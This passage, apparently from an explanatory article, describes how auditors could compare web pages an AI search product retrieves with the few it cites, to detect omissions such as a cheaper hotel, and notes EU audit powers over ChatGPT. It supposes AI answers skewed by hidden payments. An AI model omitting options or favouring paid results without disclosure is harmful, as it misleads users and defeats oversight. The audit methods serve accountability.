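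The developer interface is still useful because it can reveal what consumers don't see. Through this interface, ChatGPT's search returned an average of 37 web pages per question, but the answer cited only about three. If a cheaper hotel regularly appeared in the pages returned but never in the answer, the auditor would have good reason to investigate. The auditor could then check whether the consumer product left out the same hotel.

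Auditors in the EU may soon get better access. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act on 31 August 2026. ChatGPT is therefore subject to independent audits, and OpenAI must give researchers access to data. These powers would be most useful for detecting hidden payments if they covered system prompts and contracts as well as answers.
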